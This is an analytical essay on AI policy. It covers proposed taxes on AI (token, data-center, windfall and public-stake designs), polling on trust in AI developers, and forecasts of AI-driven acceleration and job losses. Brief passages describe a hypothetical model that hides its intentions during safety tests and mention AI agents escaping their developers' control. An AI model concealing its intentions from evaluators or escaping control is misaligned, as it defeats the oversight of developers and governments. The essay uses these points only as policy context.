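### When a robot tax helps

Economists usually advise governments not to tax machines and other tools, because such taxes make the economy produce less. They recommend letting companies produce as much as they can and then redistributing some of the income. A robot tax can still be worthwhile if redistribution also reduces output, for example because high income taxes discourage work.

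Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles modelled this problem in *Should Robots be Taxed?* (2022) and explained it in plainer terms on VoxEU. In their model, robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. People choose their skills before they start work, and those already in routine jobs cannot retrain. As robots get cheaper, these workers fall further behind, and a robot tax supports their wages. Younger people can choose other occupations, so the best tax drops to zero once the current routine workers have retired. That could take 40 years if the youngest of them are 25.

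This model does not fit AI well. The best evidence of harm so far concerns beginners, who in the model are free to choose a safer occupation. A student who chose programming in 2021 could not have known what AI would do by the time she graduated. If AI keeps spreading to new occupations, nobody will know which skills are safe.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculated that a robot tax should be between 1% and 3.7% of the robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?* Their tax is smaller than the 10% automation tax partly because they wanted to reduce inequality, while Acemoglu and colleagues wanted to offset a tax system that discourages hiring. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning also found that the best tax may shrink as automation spreads and inequality grows. This is because the case for the tax depends on how much one more robot would widen the pay gap,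 which can be small even when the gap is already wide.

These results assume that people still earn much of their income by working. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider what happens if they don't. In the first of their two stages, AI gradually displaces workers but people still buy what the economy produces. They argue that governments should then tax spending more and wages less, and look for ways to tax profits above what investors need to keep investing. They argue against taxing computing power at this stage, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

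In the second stage, AI systems run companies and reinvest almost everything in more data centers and power plants. There are few wages, little human spending and little reported profit to tax. *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood's technical paper, therefore considers taxing the AI systems' accumulation of resources directly. The best rate would depend on how willing people are to consume less now to have more later. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's economic advisory council, though the company had no say in the analysis.

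The advice could therefore reverse within a few years, and a legislature would have to notice the change in time. AI developers already resemble the second stage a little. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

### The main designs

By October 2026, Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026) had given an overview of the proposals, and Ramzanali's list had 34 designs, sorted by who would pay. The table groups the proposals most relevant to jobs and AI developers.

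| Design | Who pays | Behavior it may change | Effect on training and internal research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | AI companies, and customers through higher prices | Less use of AI if the rate is high | Little, if it covers only sales |
| Tax on automation or layoffs | Employers | Fewer dismissals, but possibly less hiring | Almost none |
| Data-center or chip tax | Data-center operators and chip buyers | Less construction, or construction abroad | Higher costs |
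| Windfall or higher corporate tax | Profitable companies and their investors | Less investment in risky ventures | Possibly less funding |
| Public stake | Existing shareholders | Less selling of new shares; government votes on company decisions | Harder fundraising, and possibly a vote to slow down |

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, criticize lawmakers for asking which tax to adopt before deciding what it was for. The aims of protecting jobs and raising revenue conflict, because a tax that stops employers from replacing people with AI raises little money from AI.

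### Casar's token tax

Representative Greg Casar wrote in The American Prospect that an AI tax should both slow job losses and pay for jobs. In August 2026 he introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, a month before he and Bernie Sanders announced their bill to ban superintelligence.

One bill would charge AI companies the higher of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. The rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5%. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, unions, schools and nonprofits to create jobs in fields such as housing, child care and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be at least 30 hours a week and include health insurance and paid leave, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary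 by the bill-tracking service PRIA.

In a New York Times interview reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said that companies that redefined a token to avoid the two-part tax would still owe tax on their revenue. He prefers it to a corporate tax because he expects AI use to grow along with layoffs. Common Dreams also quotes him as saying that the tax would work even if employers laid people off before AI companies made a profit. He would rather pay for jobs than for a basic income, and compares relying on retraining to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic".

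If a company sells its tokens at market value, the 3% revenue tax is always higher than the token tax. The token tax would apply only if the tokens were worth more than 1.5 times the company's revenue, for instance because it gave many of them away.

At current unemployment the bill would create few jobs. On $50 billion of sales, a 3% tax raises $1.5 billion, enough for 20,000 jobs if each costs $75,000 a year in pay, benefits and administration. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist who supports the bill, says the tax will raise little money if AI companies are wrong about replacing millions of workers. But AI sales and job losses need not rise together, because companies could buy a lot of AI and keep their staff, or replace many people with very cheap AI.

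The bill's unemployment trigger is also imperfect. It uses U-4, which counts unemployed people and those who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs, but would miss graduates who settle for other work or more study. A recession caused by high interest rates would also raise the tax, even if AI had eliminated no jobs. Still, the 5% trigger would take effect much sooner than the 8.5% trigger for the longest unemployment benefits in Ron Wyden's bill.

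Korinek and Lockwood's token tax would do nearly the opposite of what Casar wants. It would tax consumers who use chatbots but exempt businesses, so that it didn't discourage investment or build up as companies bought from each other. TaxProf Blog quotes a New York Times example in which somebody who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter pays the tax, but somebody who uses it for an advertising campaign does not. An insurer that replaced its claims clerks with AI would also pay nothing. The exemption makes sense for a government that mainly needs revenue, but it would be very hard to explain to workers who lost their jobs to AI.

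Casar's bill went to two House committees and will lapse with this Congress in January, so he would have to introduce it again.

### Taxing employers that automate

A tax on employers would apply directly to the clerk's company. Ramzanali lists several versions, including a robot tax, a layoff tax and a surcharge for each displaced worker. He cites a June 2026 poll by the research arm of the progressive Working Families movement, in which 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI.

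Taxing automation is difficult because it requires deciding which machines or programs have replaced which workers. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an economist who leads the American Action Forum, asked what counts as one robot. Software is even harder to count, since one program may do a tenth of the work of 500 people. Employers would also have more reason to deny that AI caused a layoff if admitting it meant a tax bill. Casar's bill has this problem with open-weight models, which a company can download and run itself, because the company would owe the tax only if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs.

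A layoff tax is easier to administer because it can apply to every dismissal, whatever the cause. But a company that shrinks only by not replacing people who leave would never pay it. Employers might also hire fewer beginners if dismissing them later became expensive, which would hurt the workers with the most evidence of harm from AI.

### Data centers, chips and profits

Data centers are much easier to find than robots. In August, Wyden's Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee published *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which would tax the gross receipts of US data centers at a "low single-digit rate". Operators would owe less on equipment installed before 2024. Wyden wants to prioritize spending the revenue on people whom AI harms economically.

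The staff would also stop new data centers from using 100% bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. A profitable company that buys $1 billion of chips saves $210 million in tax immediately this way. If it had to take the deduction in five equal yearly parts, starting at once, the saving would be worth about $181 million at an 8% interest rate. Losing the benefit would therefore cost the company about $29 million, or 3% of the price of the chips. A separate bill by Senator Mark Warner would make a similar change and raise $29.9 billion over ten years, according to Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*.

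Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity for larger data centers. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Wyden's staff estimate the largest companies' data-center spending this year at roughly $700 billion, so the tax would equal about 0.25% of that spending. Ramzanali's list also includes taxes on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. These would raise the cost of computing for both training models and serving customers.

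In principle, taxing profits disturbs business decisions less, because the most profitable way to run a company is still the most profitable after the government takes its share. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, favor reforms that would tax AI investors' growing wealth before it escapes tax altogether. Gordon and Patel also prefer higher taxes on capital in general to a special tax on AI.

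Frontier developers are an unusual case because investors fund years of losses in the hope of an enormous profit. Suppose an investor can pay $10 billion for a one in five chance of getting back $60 billion. The average return is $12 billion, so the investment is worth making. A 50% windfall tax on the $50 billion profit would reduce the average return to $7 billion, and the investor would stay away. If the government also refunded half of any loss, the average return would be $11 billion and the investor would go ahead. A windfall tax could therefore slow frontier development a lot or hardly at all, depending on how it treats losses.

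### A public share of the companies

The largest proposal is Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a Senate bill from June 2026. Companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI receipts would pay a tax in shares, not cash. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public fund, which would own half of it. Large companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations first.

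LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* estimates that the fund's stakes would be worth $7 trillion. Under the bill, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion. That is about $1,000 for each American, the same as Alaska's oil fund paid residents in 2025 and far less than a lost salary. Even this would be hard to pay at first, because the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares. The cash would have to come from the companies, and the leading developers don't make a profit.

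A payment in shares would take no money out of a developer's budget, but it would make raising money harder. Whenever a company sold new shares or gave them to employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. A developer that sells shares to buy computing power would have to issue about twice as many to raise the same amount, so it might borrow instead.

The fund could also influence how companies develop AI. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose board members, who could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. With half the votes, the commission could block many decisions, and it might persuade a company like Magma to delay a dangerous model. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate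 competing companies, so it probably could not arrange for Magma's rivals to wait as well.

Public ownership could also make a delay less popular. If every American received a yearly payment that depended on the value of AI companies, a law that halved the companies' share prices would eventually halve the payment. Alaskans have a similar interest in their oil fund.

Some Republicans are also interested in public stakes in AI companies. In June 2026, Garekar reported that President Trump was preparing to discuss government shareholdings with the companies' heads. Leddy reports in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* that Republicans in Congress have mostly said little about new AI taxes. Senator Josh Hawley, however, called the effort to tax AI companies "not bad".

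### What the developers have proposed

Sanders's bill quotes OpenAI and Anthropic in its support, though neither quotation mentions giving up half of the company. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth that AI produces. Anthropic has proposed a sovereign wealth fund to "shape the sector's behavior" and distribute wealth from AI more fairly.

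Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further on taxes than most of his peers. In May 2025 he suggested to Axios that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue could go to the government, the starting rate on revenue in Casar's bill. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), he argued that extreme inequality would justify a stronger tax policy. He warned billionaires that if they didn't support a good version, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had long expected severe disruption, said in May that a "jobs apocalypse" now looked less likely.

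Developers can fairly easily accept a small tax that applies to all of them, since customers would pay part of it and it wouldn't help their competitors. They may also prefer it to a restriction on what they can build. Supporting a general idea is easier still. When Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the taxes and public-ownership plans before Congress, neither replied.

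### Would a tax slow frontier research?

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down or send it abroad. ITIF, a think tank that opposes taxes on computing, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that such a tax would do little to slow global progress because companies would build elsewhere. Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates are already attracting data centers or trying to. The objection is strong against a tax on American data centers but weaker against the surcharge described in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026). The seller would add that surcharge when a customer uses a model, so an American customer would pay it wherever the data center was.

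A tax on sales doesn't apply to training or to internal research, such as thousands of AI agents running experiments for the company that made them, because neither involves a sale. The tax could encourage internal research, because a developer with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between customers and its own experiments, and the tax makes customers slightly less profitable. But lower revenue would also leave less money for chips, so the overall effect could be to increase or reduce research.

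Casar's bill may tax some internal use of AI, but descriptions of it differ. His office says the tax applies to tokens that companies sell, while PRIA says it applies to tokens they process, with exceptions for some research. If internal tokens counted, a company that used most of its AI for its own research could owe far more than it would if only sold tokens were taxed.

Wyden's proposal covers internal use more clearly. For the largest operators, the government would treat a data center's taxable receipts as at least its costs plus a profit margin, even if the data center sold nothing. If a developer spent $10 billion a year on a data center used only for training, a 10% margin would bring its taxable receipts to $11 billion. The developer would owe $330 million at a 3% rate, but nothing under a token tax on sales.

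Even that would hardly slow the developer. The tax would make its computing 3.3% more expensive. If its budget is fixed and the computing it can buy would otherwise double every year, the tax would delay it by less than three weeks in reaching any given level of computing. The delay would be longer if investors also withdrew money. To delay the developer by six months, the shortest period that Karnofsky's Magma can wait, a tax would have to raise the cost of computing by about 41%.

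*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) includes the risks of rapid frontier development among the harms that taxes might address. The tax rates now before Congress are much too low to address those risks by making computing expensive. A government that wanted to delay development by six months would do better to order the delay directly.

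## Public trust in AI developers

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and most expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but there is little evidence that expecting job losses causes the distrust. Distrust matters for safety because a government deciding whether to order a delay has to rely partly on the developer's account of its newest model, which the developer knows far better than anyone else does.

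### Three opinions that polls mix together

A person can dislike AI, distrust the companies that build it, or want the government to regulate it without holding the other two opinions. For example, a programmer who enjoys using an AI tool may still want inspectors to check the company that sells it.

Four American polls from 2026 cover different parts of public trust in AI developers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports a national survey published on September 30. *Artificial Intelligence Topline Report* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) covers 1,320 adults questioned in June and July, and *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) describes Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University.

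| Opinion | Question, in short | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of AI | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | 53% harm, 34% good | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Dislike of AI | Does AI do more harm, more good, or equal amounts? | 39% harm, 9% good, 52% equal | Gallup |
| Unease about its pace | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly | Labow |
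| Distrust of companies | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 74% not so much or not at all, 24% some or a lot | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Distrust of companies | Do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | 27% some or a lot | Gallup |
| Support for regulation | Has the government done too little or too much to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much | Annenberg |
| Support for regulation | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll |

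The results on harm depended heavily on which answers the polls offered. Quinnipiac found that a majority expected more harm than good, but it offered no middle option, which most people chose when Gallup included one. Gallup's question about trust covers any business that uses AI, such as a supermarket or an insurer, so Quinnipiac's is the better measure of trust in developers. Trust in what chatbots say is separate from trust in developers. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 21% of adults thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier.

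In the Annenberg survey, heavy users of AI and non-users differed more in their overall view of AI than in their views on regulation or jobs. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative impact on the country over ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. But 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected a negative impact on jobs. Using AI may make people like it more, or people who like it may use it more, but neither using it nor liking it seems to reassure people about jobs.

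People's opinions on different AI issues can also change separately. Annenberg surveyed mostly the same people in early spring and in summer. Opposition to a local data center rose from 49% to 61%, but views of AI's overall impact and of regulation barely changed.

Many people who think AI is developing too fast want to slow it rather than stop it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted development to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it.

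### Does fear for jobs cause the distrust?

The best evidence that the threat of job losses lowers trust comes from young adults. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%, according to Gallup, while the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. Both changes were larger than among adults as a whole. Economists have also found the clearest signs of lost hiring in this age group.

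Fear for jobs is probably not the main cause of distrust, because the most pessimistic groups are not always the most distrustful. In Gallup's survey, young adults were slightly less likely than adults in general to expect fewer jobs (75% against 79%), yet they trusted businesses less. CBS News (2026) also found in May that younger people were less likely to foresee job losses, although an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll had found Generation Z the most pessimistic. Republicans' trust in businesses fell more than that of any other political group, from 41% to 35%, but in Annenberg's spring survey only 21% of them worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, compared with 35% of Democrats.

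Expecting fewer jobs and lacking trust in businesses are both so common that it is easy to mistake their overlap for a link. If 79% of people hold the first view and 73% hold the second, 58% would hold both even if the two were unrelated.

People also have reasons for distrust other than job losses. More of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to harm privacy (69%) and children's safety online (61%) than jobs (58%). In Quinnipiac's March poll, two-thirds thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI, according to BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools*. The most extreme hostility can also be unrelated to work. In April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to Transformer, had written about the risk that AI would cause human extinction.

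Some of the distrust comes from a general distrust of institutions. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of adults trust information from government agencies. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said neither could do a good job, more than chose either party. A public this suspicious would probably be wary of AI companies even if AI had no effect on employment.

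People also seem to worry more about other people's jobs than their own. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% of adults, or about 41% of those who were working, worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Far more expect AI to hurt employment in general. Job fears and distrust of AI developers could still be linked, because a worker who feels safe may resent companies that she thinks will put her neighbors or children out of work.

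A better test would be to follow the same people over time and check whether those whose employers stop hiring lose trust in AI companies faster than others. Annenberg already surveys most of its respondents more than once, so it could add a question about the companies at little cost.

### Perceived risk and support for regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found little sign that people want regulation because they distrust AI companies. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

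Respondents first rated how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3 overall and 5.4 in the United States. After adjusting for age, education, income, country and other characteristics, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. People with high trust in technology firms scored 0.13 points higher than those with low trust, a difference small enough to be chance. The theory predicts the opposite, that people who trust these firms want less regulation.

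These are correlations, and Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this part of the analysis in advance. They also asked about technology companies in general, so the result might differ for AI developers.

The main part of the study was an experiment. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied three features of every proposal:

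- whether it aimed to protect people from AI's harms or to promote innovation;
- whether governments or technology firms would write it;
- whether it would apply nationally or internationally.

Because the proposals' features varied at random, respondents' choices show how much each feature mattered. Proposals aimed at safety won about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a 12-point gap roughly four times as large as the preference for government over company rules. About four in ten respondents failed a deliberately hard attention check, but excluding them hardly changed the results.

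Respondents with little trust in technology firms more strongly preferred that government write the rules, though even those who trusted the firms leaned slightly toward government. Distrust may therefore have more effect on who regulates AI than on whether it is regulated.

Respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms for setting rules on AI in the workplace. They preferred safety over innovation in this area, especially if they expected AI to affect them badly at work. But someone choosing "safety against AI harms" in a question about workplaces may have been thinking of layoffs or surveillance, so a frontier developer shouldn't take such answers as support for testing models for dangerous abilities.

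A person's type of occupation made no significant difference to their support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this is because people in all occupations worry about job losses. Perhaps also few people think about their own job when asked whether AI needs regulation.

### Predicting the losses and profiting from them

The most famous forecast of AI job losses comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a company that sells AI. Free Systems reports that he warned that within five years half of entry-level office jobs could be gone and 10% to 20% of workers could be unemployed. He made the forecast in May 2025, so it runs until 2030.

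With a labor force of about 170 million and unemployment at about 4%, a rate of 10% would mean roughly 10 million more people out of work, and 20% would mean 27 million. Losing entry-level office jobs would not be enough to raise unemployment that far. If a quarter of the 31.9 million white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute counted are entry-level, there are about 8 million of them. If half of those disappeared and everyone who lost one stayed unemployed, unemployment would rise by about 2.3 points, to between 6% and 7%. Amodei may have a wider group of office workers in mind, but to reach even 10%, the losses would probably have to spread to experienced staff or to other kinds of work. Half of entry-level office jobs could therefore disappear, as he forecasts, without unemployment reaching 10%, and that might still be enough to cause the backlash that Andy Hall expects.

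Amodei told Axios that most people don't know what is coming and that AI companies have a duty to be honest about it. He expected critics to say he was exaggerating to promote his product, and asked them to consider what would happen if he was right. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of presenting AI as so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang also has an interest, because Nvidia sells chips to companies that want the public to welcome AI.

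Amodei's forecast works as marketing, because the claim that software can do half the work of junior analysts appeals to investors and to anyone who pays junior analysts. But a company that only wanted customers could tell employers this in private. By saying it in public, Amodei gave Bernie Sanders a quotation for his bill to stop data-center construction, and he has invited taxes on his own industry. Salesmanship alone is therefore a less convincing explanation, although he could sincerely believe the forecast and still benefit from it. His motives don't settle whether he is right. Unemployment has barely moved since he spoke, but most of the five years the forecast covers remain.

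Amodei's warnings have not made young people trust him. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports a CNBC and Generation Lab survey in which more than three in four people aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. About 70% distrusted Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The difference may mean little, because people may say they don't trust someone they have barely heard of.

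Some AI safety researchers share the suspicion. Transformer quotes two of the 17 experts surveyed about the field's mistakes around 2024. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something had gone wrong. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, said that outsiders can't easily judge stated motives that lead to the same results as deliberately seeking power.

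### Can the companies write a new social contract?

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to their forecasts by proposing policies for an economy with much less work, including public wealth funds, new taxes and, in OpenAI's case, a 32-hour week with no cut in pay. Hall argues in his Free Systems essay that such plans will not hold.

The first is historical. In his account, major social contracts came out of conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from strikers, the populist senator Huey Long and a mass movement for old-age pensions. Britain built its postwar welfare state after the war had mobilized the whole population and organized labor had grown strong.

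Hall also doubts that the public would see the terms as legitimate. The companies responsible for the disruption would write them, partly to preserve their own position afterwards, before the people affected had organized or knew what they had lost. He compares this to a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't begun. Similarly, a crash victim who takes an insurer's check before seeing a doctor will feel free to ask for more once she knows how badly she is hurt.

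His third reason is that people will demand more than they are offered. The populist left already wanted rent control, state-run grocery stores and heavy taxes on wealth before AI had caused much unemployment, so a shorter working week is unlikely to satisfy people after mass layoffs. Events so far support him. A month after his essay appeared, and without any mass layoffs, Sanders proposed to give the public half of the largest AI companies.

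Germany is the best historical counterexample. In the 1880s Otto von Bismarck's government introduced health, accident and old-age insurance, largely to weaken the socialists, and the system still exists in some form. It did not win the workers' loyalty, since the Social Democrats kept growing and became the largest party in parliament in 1912. Bismarck's government could also make the insurance compulsory, which no AI company can do.

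The best reply to Hall is that companies are more willing to promise a share of enormous profits before they know which of them will earn any. If everybody waits until voters are angry, the successful companies will be richer and their shareholders will have more to lose. An early promise could therefore be worth having even if it is too small, as long as someone outside the company can enforce it.

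Hall accepts part of this. The policies he wants to prepare in advance include promises by the companies that, once unemployment reaches a set level, they will share profits and compensate people who lose jobs. He also wants the companies to publish data on how people use AI and whose work it displaces. But this plan depends on trust too, because voters who distrust a developer may not believe its figures on the jobs it has destroyed, and many would not believe a government agency's figures either. Letting outside researchers examine the raw data would help.

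### How lost trust could affect safety

Polling suggests that people can believe warnings about AI without trusting the companies that issue them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders, so at least 47% held both views. Some of the concern probably came from scientists, or from news about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control.

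A specific warning may be harder to believe. Suppose Magma, Karnofsky's imaginary company, tells officials that its new model can hide its intentions during tests, and asks them to make every developer wait six months. Officials would have few independent ways to check the claim, and could suspect Magma of trying to hold back a rival that was about to overtake it. This distrust might make them hesitate, though that is conjecture. The nearest real case suggests that competition with China is another obstacle. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of frontier developers have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump resisted because he feared that China would gain an advantage, which would be a reason to refuse even if he fully believed the developers.

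Voluntary safety commitments may be more valuable than the polls on trust imply. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people preferred safety rules written by technology firms to innovation rules written by governments. But they may have assumed that the firms would follow their own rules, and the 86% who want independent standards suggest that most Americans would like someone to check. Distrust could make companies less likely to keep their promises, because a company that gets no credit for an expensive delay has less reason to promise one, but whether it does is unknown. A law that makes companies publish their safety plans, such as California's SB 53, reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to check whether a company followed its plan.

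The effect on cooperation with governments is the most speculative. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of how Trump has handled AI, and quote a Utah science teacher's complaint that Trump lets the companies do whatever they want. After midterms in which campaign groups attacked candidates for taking the industry's money, other politicians may also avoid appearing close to developers. But governments can't simply stop dealing with the companies, which have most of the experts and all of the newest models, so they might cooperate more quietly or rely more on inspections and subpoenas.

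Inspections could be better for safety than a friendly partnership between the government and developers, because a government that doubts a developer has more reason to test its models than to accept its word. But the government would need inspectors who understand frontier models, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers.

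## Will the political response come before transformative AI?

People who disagree about whether to plan on today's politics may agree about how voters react to unemployment and disagree only about when transformative AI will arrive. Someone who thinks it is a year away can plan on today's politics and still accept that job losses will eventually change them. To do the same, someone who expects it at the end of 2033 would have to assume that two presidential elections, and probably a recession, will make no difference.

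### How fast AI is improving

The best outside evidence on the current pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, reviewing internal data that included results for unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast.

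The estimate is uncertain. The public case for it rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can't check which analysis is best because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

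Suppose a dangerous capability was four years away at the old pace. At twice that pace, it would arrive at the end of 2028, just after the next presidential election. At three times the old pace, it would arrive in the spring of 2028, before the election, and at 1.3 times, in early 2030, a year into the next president's term. None of these rates would surprise METR.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the finding implies a much larger speedup for the researchers themselves. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a model's capability depends on both its training compute and its algorithms. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labor and also computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

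pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

Without extra computing power, research labor would have to grow to between four and nine times its old level. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about 12 times.

If better models then speed up the researchers further, the gains compound, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same formula gives reason to doubt this, because progress rises only with the square root of labor. Doubling it again would take four times as much labor, and more if experiments matter more than Cotra assumes. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make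 highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Forecasters who follow this evidence closely keep moving their dates. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which would put that transition between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. By this they mean AI that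 a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Even the most bullish of them had previously given this only a 50% chance before 2029.

Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* were far more cautious. They gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outperforms everyone at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. The scenario also requires robots that do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people, so AI could take over AI research in 2027 and still fall short of that scenario in 2030. The economists also answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before METR's assessment.

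The accuracy of past forecasts is some guide to which group to believe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that what the company heads expect in six months will take six to 18 months.

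According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Amodei thought in early 2026 that "powerful AI" was one or two years away. If his estimate is stretched by up to three times, following Todd's rule, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2032, with at most one presidential election before then. But the rule is based on much shorter forecasts and may not hold for this one.

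### When job losses would show

Goldman Sachs expects employers to keep hiring and firing little through 2027, and AI to displace more workers only in later years, Cameron reports.

The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected unemployment of about 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progressed rapidly. An increase from 4.1% to 6% is just short of the two points at which Andy Hall expects a backlash. But the unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one also falls, from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030. Together, the two forecasts give the share of adults with a job:

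now: 62.6% × (1 − 0.041) ≈ 60.0%

2030: 59.1% × (1 − 0.06) ≈ 55.6%

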